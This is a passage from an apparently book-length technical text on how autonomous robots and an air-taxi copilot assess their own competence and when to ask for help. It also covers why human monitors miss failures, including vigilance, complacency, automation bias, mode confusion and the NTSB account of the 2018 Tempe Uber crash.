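If 80% of the runs arrive 5 minutes early and 20% arrive 10 minutes late, then U = 0.8 × 5 = 4 and L = 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the score is 2/6, or about 0.33. If the late runs are instead 30 minutes late, the success rate is still 80%, but L rises to 6 and the score falls to −2/10 = −0.2. Unlike the success rate, the score reflects how bad the failures are.

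It helps to notice that U − L is just the average margin over all the runs. The score is therefore positive whenever the average run beats the standard, and this makes it easy to misread. Very different risks can produce the same number, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. The last two rows below are invented to match the first:

| Simulated runs | U | L | Score | Runs that meet the standard |
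|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% are 5 min early, 20% are 10 min late | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 80% are 5 min early, 20% are 30 min late | 4 | 6 | −0.2 | 80% |
| 99% are 2 min early, 1% are 99 min late | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 99% |
| 10% are 36 min early, 90% are 2 min late | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.33 | 10% |

A supervisor who sees only "0.33" cannot tell a truck that nearly always arrives on time from one that nearly always arrives late. The obvious remedy is to show the success rate beside the score. When only success or failure matters, Israelsen and colleagues count how many runs meet the standard and how many miss it, ignoring by how much. For a success rate of p, the same formula then gives 2p − 1, which is 0.6 in both 80% cases.

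Choosing which outcome to measure is harder when safety matters. The doughnut truck gains 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each step it spends on the road. Adding these up hides the difference between a slow trip and a captured truck. Israelsen and colleagues concede that their score for total points measures the truck's ability to reach its goal quickly, and they suggest a separate score for each outcome. An air taxi would certainly need separate scores, because no number of early arrivals should cancel out a simulated collision.

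A low score also has several possible causes. In one case the truck had the best possible plan, but the roads made the job so hard that the gang caught it slightly more often than it got through in 10,000 simulated runs. In another case the score was −1 because the planner had not finished its search, although a finished plan could handle that road network well. The prediction was right both times, but the supervisor should cancel the first delivery and could save the second by giving the planner more computing time. Israelsen and colleagues therefore want outcome and solver quality reported together.

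### Reassessing when the unexpected happens

A score computed before departure goes out of date once the world changes, but recomputing it every second would mean repeatedly simulating the rest of the task. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes recomputing it only when an observation differs from what the agent predicted. Before the task, the agent simulates it, reports a score, and stores its predictions for each moment. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction. If the two differ enough, it simulates the rest of the task from its present position and reports a new score.

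The comparison uses the surprise index, the total probability of everything the model rated less likely than what occurred. An index near 1 means the observation was about what the model predicted, and an index near 0 means it was very improbable. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will be 8 metres along its path, with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 7 metres, the index is 0.32. At 6 metres it is just under 0.05, which would trigger a reassessment if the threshold is 0.05. When the agent monitors several quantities, it uses the lowest index among them.

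Conlon and colleagues simulated a delivery task in which an agent chose among three destinations in terrain with craters and dust, with 100 attempts per condition. Reassessment made no difference compared with a single assessment at the start when the terrain stayed the same, but the agent that reassessed made significantly more deliveries when the craters and dust moved after it had set out. In a second experiment, its confidence also rose when the task became easier, which matters for a person who has taken over and wants to know when to hand control back.

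Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tested the method on a real wheeled robot. Over 20 runs, the surprise index averaged 0.91 when the robot's model included the sandbags on its path. It averaged 0.60 when the model left them out, and 0.26 when a cardboard box missing from the model blocked the way. The differences were larger in simulation.

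Reassessment is slow, though. It took 46 seconds on average, with ten runs of a detailed simulator, while computing the surprise index took 3 milliseconds. The air taxi pilot in the earlier example had only 20 seconds. A faster simulator would help, but in an emergency like that one, the surprise index would have to serve as the warning, with no forecast of how the landing will end.

The designers must also choose the threshold. In Conlon and colleagues' tests, a higher threshold kept the reported confidence closer to the truth but took more computing time. A higher threshold also triggers more needless reassessments. Even if the model is right, the index falls below 0.05 by chance in one check out of twenty. With one independent check a second, the probability of at least one needless reassessment in a minute is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The true figure should be lower because real checks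 are not independent. A robot that is a little ahead now will probably be a little ahead a second later.

(The 2024 article also rescales the outcome score to run from 0 to 1. As printed, the formula can't give a value below 0.5, because it scales the ratio of U to L directly, and that ratio is never negative. Israelsen and colleagues scale its logarithm, which would give roughly U/(U + L). The robot did report "very bad" confidence, meaning a value below 0.25, so the software presumably did something closer to this.)

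Conlon and colleagues ended with ten demonstrations in which a box blocked the robot. The robot reported very bad confidence, the supervisor steered it around the box, and the robot then reported very good confidence and finished the trip. The demonstrations show that the parts work together, but they don't show how other supervisors would do, because the supervisor was the article's first author, who knew what the reports meant and that a box was coming.

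### What the reports do for the people who read them

An earlier experiment with reports given before each task provides better evidence about people. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive itself, switch between the two at any time, or give up. Falling into a crater ended the task. Debris knocked the robot off course only when it was driving itself.

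Participants started each task with five bonus points, which became money at the end. They lost all five if they failed, three if they gave up, and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand, so they earned more by letting the robot drive when it could do so successfully.

One group saw informed confidence reports, which the software calculated from 100 simulated runs and worded on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Another group saw reports that the software picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks without a report. The experimenters also had some robots drive according to their plan and others make about half of their moves at random.

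Participants failed less often with informed reports than with none. Over 904 tasks, the effect size (Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1) was 0.22, compared with 0.35 for having a robot that drove well rather than half at random. The statistical test seems to treat the tasks as independent, although at most 155 people did them, so the result is somewhat less certain than its p-value (below 0.0001) suggests. People also gave up more often when they saw a report. Some of the avoided failures may therefore have become abandoned tasks, which is still better than failing if the robot is expensive.

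Participants drove the robot themselves for more of the moves after a "bad" or "very bad" report and left more moves to the robot after a better one. Their trust ratings rose only slightly, and the increases were not statistically significant. This fits the earlier point that trust ratings are a poor guide to whether a display works.

Participants tended to follow the robot's reports whether or not they were accurate. Even a random label influenced them, though they could see the map near the robot and watch how it drove. An inaccurate self-assessment can therefore be worse than none, because people may hand control to a robot that is about to fail.

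Israelsen and colleagues summarise a similar experiment in which 255 online participants approved or cancelled doughnut deliveries. Those who saw reports on both outcome and solver quality completed more deliveries than the other groups. In both experiments, participants read the report before the robot set off, with time to think and only a small bonus at stake. A pilot who receives a new report halfway down an approach has much less time and far more at stake.

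### Asking for help when more than one action is plausible

A robot can also ask a question when it has to choose between actions. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot should ask which bowl if it is unsure, but asking about everything would make it useless. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) offered a rule for when to ask, and much later work builds on it. A language model proposes a few possible actions and gives each a probability, and a statistical method called conformal prediction selects the plausible ones.

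The method works as follows:

1. The designers collect n example situations like those the robot will meet, and record the right action in each.
2. For each example, they calculate how far the probability that the planner gave to the right action fell short of 1.
3. They choose a tolerated error rate, ε, and sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest. The one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, is the cut-off q.
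4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one action is left, the robot performs it. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest shortfall. If that shortfall is 0.85, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.15. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. If the plastic bowl gets 0.90 and the metal bowl 0.06, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead.

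The method guarantees that the robot keeps the right action with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its shortfall is equally likely to have any rank among all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the robot keeps the right action. The guarantee holds even if the planner's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor planner leaves more actions in the set, so the robot asks for help more often.

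The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the examples and the new situation are statistically alike, so shuffling their order would make no difference. If the designers collected their examples in tidy kitchens and the robot works in a cluttered one, the guarantee no longer applies, and the calculation will not reveal this. The task can also fail if the person does not answer the robot's question correctly.

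The guarantee is also an average over all situations, so the error rate can be much higher when the robot acts alone. Suppose a robot asks for help in 80% of situations and acts alone in the other 20%. It could be wrong half the time when it acts alone and still meet a 10% error rate overall, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A person might reasonably assume that the robot is 90% likely to be right when it doesn't ask, but in this example the chance is only 50%. Designers who want a guarantee for the cases where the robot doesn't ask have to measure errors in those cases separately.

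In a task with several steps, the chances multiply, as they do over the steps of a correction, so a 90% guarantee for each step gives a much weaker guarantee for the whole task. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences of actions, so that the guarantee covers the complete task.

Later work has tried to relax the requirement that the future resemble the examples. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a robot adjusts its estimate of uncertainty whenever a person gives it feedback during use. If the person starts doing the task differently, the robot's errors increase and it asks for help more often. But this method offers a different kind of guarantee, about the error rate over a long period. That may be enough for a robot that sorts objects all day, but an air taxi pilot needs assurance about the next landing.

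The air taxi copilot could use the same rule to choose a position source. If GPS and lidar both stay in the set, it would ask the pilot. But the pilot in the earlier example needed 11 seconds to diagnose the problem and choose a response, so if the copilot asks with less time than that left, it needs a safe default in case the pilot doesn't answer.

### Failure detectors for learned robots

In many newer robots, a neural network called a policy, trained on demonstrations, turns camera images directly into movements. These robots have no explicit model in which to simulate a task, so researchers build a separate failure detector that calculates a warning score at each moment and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

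Failures are rare or hard to collect, so *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) presents a detector that learns from successful runs alone. It measures how unusual the policy's inputs and outputs are compared with those runs. This is an out-of-distribution test, which checks whether new data differ from the training data. Conformal prediction sets the threshold, which can change during a task because some stages naturally vary more than others.

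In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and produce movements. They trained a failure detector on the numbers inside these networks, using both successful and failed attempts. The internal patterns that went with failure were similar enough across tasks for the detector to work on tasks that were not in its training data. This helps makers of general-purpose robots, who can't build a new detector for every job. Gu and colleagues also measured the trade-off between accuracy and speed, since a detector that waits for more evidence leaves less time to stop the robot.

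Here the conformal threshold gives a different guarantee from the one in Ren and colleagues' work. If the designers calibrate it on successful runs with an error rate of 5%, at most about 5% of similar successful runs will set off an alarm. This doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 2% of runs fail, and the detector catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of the rest. In 1,000 runs, it gives 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. People who get many false alarms may stop responding to alarms.

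### When the model of the world is wrong

The main objection to self-assessment is that the agent marks its own work. If its model of the world is wrong, the simulated runs are wrong in the same way, and the score can be high when the danger is greatest. Israelsen and colleagues accept this and compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something overrate their ability because they lack the knowledge to judge it.

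Suppose the air taxi's model assumes that each of its three position sources fails in 1 landing out of 100, independently of the others. Two or more will then fail together in about 3 landings out of 10,000, so the simulated landings look very safe. But if the inertial unit regularly corrects itself from the lidar, a lidar error spreads to both, and two sources fail together in at least 1 landing out of 100, over 30 times as often as the model predicts. The copilot would also follow the two wrong sources over a correct GPS. Simulating a million more landings would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, because the model would still assume that the sources fail independently.

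Something like this may have happened in the 2022 experiment. Conlon and colleagues' description suggests that the software simulated the robot's normal plan even for robots that went on to make half of their moves at random. If so, some of the "informed" reports described a robot that drove better than the one participants had.

Surprise measures partly address this problem because they use observations that the model did not produce. They have helped when the model had the wrong map, but the tests made the model easy to correct. In the simulated deliveries, the agent's model had exactly the right rules of movement and lacked only the new positions of the craters and dust. On the real robot, the camera identified each obstacle from printed markers. Conlon and colleagues note that a cardboard box and a concrete block may look the same size to a sensor, although a robot can push through only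 the box. A surprise measure can show that something is wrong, but the agent still needs the right correction to make a useful new forecast.

The index can also miss an error if the model's predictions are too vague. If the air taxi's computer predicts its position with a standard deviation of 20 metres, an error of 15 metres gives an index of about 0.45, which is far too high to trigger an alarm. The index also depends on correct observations. In the lidar example, the aircraft follows the wrong position while the faulty sources show it exactly on course, so the index stays high throughout the descent.

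Out-of-distribution tests don't depend on a forecast of the task, so they can raise an alarm even when the simulated outcome looks good. Their weakness is that they measure how unusual an input is, not how dangerous it is. A newly painted roof may look very unlike the training images and have no effect on the landing. The tests can also miss danger, since three ordinary-looking sensor readings can lead to a fatal accident if two of them share an error. How well such a test works depends on which features it compares, and designers choose those features with the same incomplete knowledge they used to build the model.

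Another reply is to check the self-assessments against the record. Israelsen and colleagues suggest the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A robot that predicts 80% and succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.16 on average, while one that predicts 95% with the same success rate scores 0.18. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich train a second model to correct the robot's self-assessment. In a simulated navigation task and a task with a real robot arm, this model adjusted the probabilities about as well as standard methods. It also separated successes from failures much better when the original assessment did this badly. Both methods need a good number of past failures to learn from, and a safe aircraft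 has too few.

The best protection is probably a monitor that shares as little as possible with the system it checks. For the air taxi, this could be a radio beacon on the landing pad that gives the aircraft's position without using GPS, lidar or the inertial unit. If the beacon's position differs from the copilot's, the pilot gets a warning however confident the copilot is. Such a monitor can be simple enough to verify thoroughly, and in runtime assurance it can even take control. But a simple monitor checks only a few things. The beacon can show that the aircraft is half a block off course, but it would miss a vehicle on the pad. The monitor's independence also needs checking, because if it uses a city map from the same database as the copilot, it will repeat any error in that map.

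## Whether people notice the failures they are asked to watch for

A radio beacon on the landing pad can reveal that the air taxi is half a block off course, but its warning helps only if the pilot notices and believes it. A pilot who has watched a steady map for too long may miss a change on it (a lapse of vigilance). One who is busy on the radio may leave an automated copilot that has always been right to monitor the map (complacency). A pilot may also accept the copilot's wrong recommendation without looking outside (automation bias), or follow everything closely but still believe that the aircraft is using lidar when it has gone back to GPS (mode confusion). A design change that prevents one of these failures may not prevent another, even though an accident investigator could call any of them inattention.

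### Vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals during a long watch. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited concerns the length of the watch, but people also miss more signals when the signals are rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a screen, much as an airport screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, partly because they gave up each search sooner.

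A good autonomous system fails far less often than one time in a hundred. To help people notice these rare failures, designers can shorten the time each person spends watching or add simulated failures for them to find. Airport software, for example, inserts pictures of weapons into some X-ray images so that screeners regularly find something and supervisors can measure how much they miss. The air taxi could also show its pilot a simulated sensor disagreement, but only during cruise, because a simulated one on final approach would create the danger it was meant to prepare the pilot for.

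### Complacency

Complacency means checking a machine less than the job requires because the machine usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and beginners show it, and simple practice does not remove it.

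Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known experiment in 1993. Volunteers at a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most of the faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. For some, the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers caught about 33% of the missed faults when reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all of the missed faults.

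These people could see the gauges clearly, but they had learned to look elsewhere because the machine behaved steadily. That is often sensible, since someone with two manual tasks will do them worse if they keep checking a machine that almost never fails. Nobody can tell sensible trust from neglect until the machine does fail.

Parasuraman and Riley, in a paper on how people use and misuse automation, list the main influences on monitoring as workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its indicators are. Designers don't want to make a copilot less reliable to keep its pilot alert, so they are left with the workload and the indicators. They could, for example, move the radio calls out of the last two minutes of the approach, or make the active position source hard to overlook.

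### Automation bias

A person with automation bias relies on the machine's advice instead of examining the evidence. Researchers disagree about where this ends and complacency begins. Parasuraman and Manzey count both acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave none as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link only the first error to automation bias and treat the second as a sign of complacency. They studied both errors at the first failure after a long run of correct advice, which is the situation an air taxi pilot would face.

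The narrower definition is more useful for design because the two failures leave the pilot needing different help. A pilot who gets no warning needs a reason to look at the map, while one who gets a wrong recommendation is already looking and needs a reason to doubt the recommendation.

Wrong advice can mislead people who know their job well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but not enough for a hospital to rely on the radiologist as an independent check.

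One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This suits a radiologist better than a pilot who has only seconds to decide. Another remedy is to show people the evidence without a recommendation. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) provide some support for this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, which combines the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally meant better routine performance and a lighter workload, but worse performance when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

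The air taxi's display crosses that line when it recommends a particular sensor instead of showing three positions on a map. Removing the recommendation would slow down every landing where it would have been right. A compromise would be to show the disagreement first and the recommendation a second or two later.

### Mode confusion

Many machines respond differently to the same command depending on their mode. Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which mode the machine is in. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Its pilots used one knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees and had instead set a rate of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep as intended, though they could not prove it.

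More vigilance might not have helped, because a crew can read a number attentively and still misunderstand it. It would be better to make the two modes look different on the display and to announce every mode change that the person did not order. The air taxi's five-second rule makes such announcements necessary, because the copilot can switch sensors by itself while the pilot is on a radio call, and the pilot will then correctly remember a setting that no longer applies.

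### The arithmetic of rare alarms

Designers often respond to poor monitoring by adding an alarm. The person no longer has to watch all the time, but has to judge whether each alarm is genuine. With the robot failure detector described earlier, most alarms were false when 2% of runs failed. Failures in flight should be far rarer, so a detector with the same accuracy would produce an even higher share of false alarms.

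Suppose failure is imminent in 1 minute out of 10,000. The detector catches 99% of these minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. In a million minutes of flight there are 100 dangerous minutes, and the detector gives an alert in 99 of them. There are also 999,900 normal minutes, which produce 9,999 false alerts. Of the 10,098 alerts, only 99 are right:

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

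The table shows what happens if the designers improve the detector in different ways.

| Detector | Dangerous minutes caught | False alarms in normal minutes | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Never misses a failure | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Two such detectors, which must both agree | 98% | 0.01% | 49% |

Cutting false alarms makes the alarm much more believable, while catching the last 1% of failures makes almost no difference. The change in the last row looks like the easiest improvement, but it requires the two detectors to make their mistakes independently, and it doubles the share of missed failures from 1% to 2%.

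On 20-minute flights, a pilot with the original detector would hear a false alarm on nearly one flight in five and meet a real failure about once in 500 flights. That pilot would learn, correctly, that the alarm is almost always wrong, but ignoring it would still be a mistake. An alert raises the chance of imminent failure from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which justifies a two-second look at the map but not breaking off the landing. The required response to an alarm of this quality should therefore be a quick check that the system makes easy, because people will stop complying if every alarm requires a drastic response.

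### A copilot that learns when to warn

Neogi and colleagues describe how the air taxi's engineers taught the copilot which warnings a pilot wanted. The copilot runs on Soar, a software framework in which rules propose actions and learned preferences determine which one is chosen. One rule proposes an alert about a position error and another proposes silence. Each rule has a number that goes up or down depending on the pilot's response. This is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties.

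False alarms fell when the engineers let the copilot learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and different phases of flight, and made sure that these did not interfere with one another. With a single preference for everything, a pilot who dismisses small GPS errors during cruise also teaches the copilot not to warn about lidar errors just before touchdown. Neogi and colleagues call the reduction in false alarms significant but give no figure for it.

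A "false alarm" here means any alert the pilot dismisses, because the copilot learns only from the pilot, though some of those alerts may be correct. The pilot in these trials was a script with fixed responses, but a real pilot who grows complacent will dismiss more alerts. The copilot will then give fewer, and each lapse will reinforce the other.

The engineers also had to decide when to stop the training, a decision Neogi and colleagues call "more an art than a science". They ran 50 trials. After about 35, the number for the alert rule had settled near 1.70 and the number for the silence rule near −1.60, so they treated the training as complete. But the result depended on the starting values, and another stopping rule could have produced a copilot with a different threshold for warning. The method provides no way to tell which threshold is right.

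Stopping matters because a learning system has to experiment. In one common scheme, which the engineers tried at high and low settings, the software picks an action with a probability proportional to *e*^(Q/T). Here Q is the action's number, and T is a "temperature" that sets how much the software experiments. If the two rules compete over the same error, the chance of silence is

1 / (1 + *e*^((1.70 + 1.60)/T))

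At a temperature of 1 this is about 4%, and at a temperature of 3 it is 25% (both temperatures are invented). A copilot that is still learning would therefore sometimes withhold a warning it has already learned to give, but it has to keep learning to adjust to a new pilot or city.

Even if the numbers stay steady over more trials, they show only that the copilot has learned the responses it has met so far. If a dangerous error occurs in 1 landing out of 10,000, 50 training landings have about a 0.5% chance of including one, so the copilot would almost certainly train only on harmless errors.

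### Who holds the information, and when they check

Even a monitor that never tires can miss a failure. A group at Penn State University led by Amy Pritchett showed this with a computer simulation of a drone cookie-delivery service. In one simulated day, five electric drones flew 30 missions, or 60 flights, and one drone had a degraded battery. If nobody noticed the problem, that drone would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight.

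The simulation divided the work among several agents, each with assumed abilities and a limit on how many tasks it could handle. Whenever authority and responsibility belonged to different agents, the software generated a monitoring task for the responsible one. The researchers compared basic, full and extended forms of monitoring, and varied which agents had which information and when the checks took place. They counted correct and false detections.

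None of the forms was perfect, and accuracy varied with how information was distributed and when the check took place. Neogi and colleagues describe a computational model and mention no human volunteers, so boredom and misplaced trust cannot explain the misses.

In an invented example, a drone has a worn battery, which can read 100% charged and still hold much less energy than a new one. A dispatcher who sees only the charge level will approve the flight, however carefully they look. A technician who sees how much charge the last flight used could spot the problem, but only after the drone has flown at least once. If the technician looks five minutes after the next take-off, they will find the problem too late to keep the drone on the ground.

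Better monitoring also added to each agent's tasks and to the information that agents had to exchange. When an agent became too busy, it made its checks too late to help. Airlines protect against this by making monitoring an explicit duty of the crew, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need an equivalent. An explicit duty would get the dispatcher to look on time, but it would not supply the missing battery figure.

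Accuracy also depended on what counted as correct. A drone can be judged against an idealised model of the process or by whether it will complete its delivery. A slightly worn battery departs from the ideal without endangering a short flight, so an alert about it would be correct by the first standard and false by the second. Anyone who quotes a detection rate for human monitoring therefore needs to say which standard they used.

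### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, drove itself while an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

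| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
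| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Hands over control at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman in good time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane as a vehicle would. She was walking steadily across the road throughout. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

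Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not signal to the operator that this was happening. If the system still could not avoid the crash within its braking limit after that second, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, not to brake hard to make the impact less severe. The operator was therefore the main protection in an emergency, but the first alert sounded a fifth of a second before the impact.

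She was not watching the road closely enough to provide that protection. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34% of the time. On an earlier pass along the same stretch, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond.

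Uber had removed other protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, after a new tablet made it easier to log events. The second operator could also watch the road, and their presence reminded the first to do the job. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands.

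Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems switched on and a driver who took no action. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations were Volvo's own and assumed ideal sensor performance, but independent track tests also showed that the car could avoid such a collision or make it much less severe.

Volvo's warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before the impact. The speeds in the crash data imply that the car was then about 48 metres away. With the road grip that police measured, an operator who braked at full force one second after the warning would have stopped about 7 metres short, and one who took a second and a half would have hit the woman at under 15 mph. A person absorbed in a television show might have taken longer, but the warning would at least have left time to respond.

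Uber had put a camera in every car that could show operators using their phones, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had recently received an award for her performance.

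The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it used two operators again, kept Volvo's braking system on, and had a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also dropped the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. Its top test speed was now 25 mph, down from 45, so the delay might still have been of some use at higher speeds.

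### Whether people are inherently bad monitors

The NTSB concluded from this crash and earlier research that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It cited aviation crashes, the grounding of a passenger ship, and studies of industrial control and air traffic control. It had also found that inattention and overreliance contributed to two crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. It argued that the better the automation is, the less likely the operator is to detect a failure.

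Neogi and colleagues read the Fitts report's conclusion as applying only to passive monitoring. They want engineers to separate human limits that hold under any design from poor performance caused by a badly chosen task or tool. Automating more of the work is the natural response if people are simply bad at monitoring, but it may make the problem worse if the task is at fault.

The 1993 experiment supports Neogi and colleagues' view, because a fixed limit on human monitoring could not produce such different results from people watching the same gauges. The Tempe crash is also weak evidence for a fixed limit, because the operator was watching television and hardly monitoring at all. Uber had given her a dull job, with a phone within reach, and seldom checked whether she was doing it.

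Other evidence shows that this problem is hard to solve through design. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable self-driving car on a test track for about half an hour. The drivers knew that the system had limits and that they were responsible, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car finally failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, 21 of them (28%) hit it while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. A camera like the one Uber later installed would have rated these drivers as attentive.

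Helpful automation can also make people worse at noticing things when they work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps. In procedures done without the software, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. But the doctors were experienced and were examining the patients themselves, so passive monitoring cannot be the whole explanation.

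The word "inherently" is therefore too strong, but the practical worry behind it is sound. People can monitor well when failures are fairly frequent, the signs are clear and little else competes for their attention. But a successful autonomous system rarely fails, and a pilot in a busy cockpit has much else to attend to. Designers can partly compensate by adding simulated faults, a second person or a task that requires the operator to use the information they are supposed to watch. In the air taxi, for example, the pilot could name the next landmark before each stage of the approach. A pilot who expects the river and sees a car park could then notice the error without an alarm.

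## Finding the cause together

A pilot who expects to see the river and sees a car park instead knows that something is wrong, but not what. The GPS or the laser scanner may be off, or the pilot may have misremembered the route. Diagnosis, which is separate from detection, means finding out which fault or outside condition caused the trouble.

Diagnosing a failure also differs from explaining a normal decision. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, distinguish the two by the questions a user might ask. A robot can answer "Why this plan and not that one?" from the model it plans with. "You are at the table, so why didn't you pick up my drink?" is about a failure that occurred while the robot carried out a sound plan. A copilot that can justify its approach path may not be able to answer the second kind of question usefully, because the model behind the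 justification may itself contain the error.

### How much of the cause a correction needs

Diagnosis can stop as soon as every remaining candidate calls for the same action. The table shows this for an air taxi whose GPS disagrees with its lidar and inertial unit. (As before, the inertial unit regularly corrects itself from the lidar, so a lidar error can spread to it.)

| Possible cause | Land using lidar and inertial unit | Land using GPS | Climb away |
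|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings distort the GPS signal | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| The GPS receiver has failed | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| A lidar error has spread to the inertial unit | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |

The pilot never needs to tell the causes in the first two rows apart, although a mechanic will have to that evening. Distinguishing them from the cause in the third row matters only if the pilot wants to land. With 20 seconds left, the pilot should climb away, provided the path is clear and the battery allows it. If there are five minutes left, it is worth diagnosing the problem because that may allow the pilot to land.

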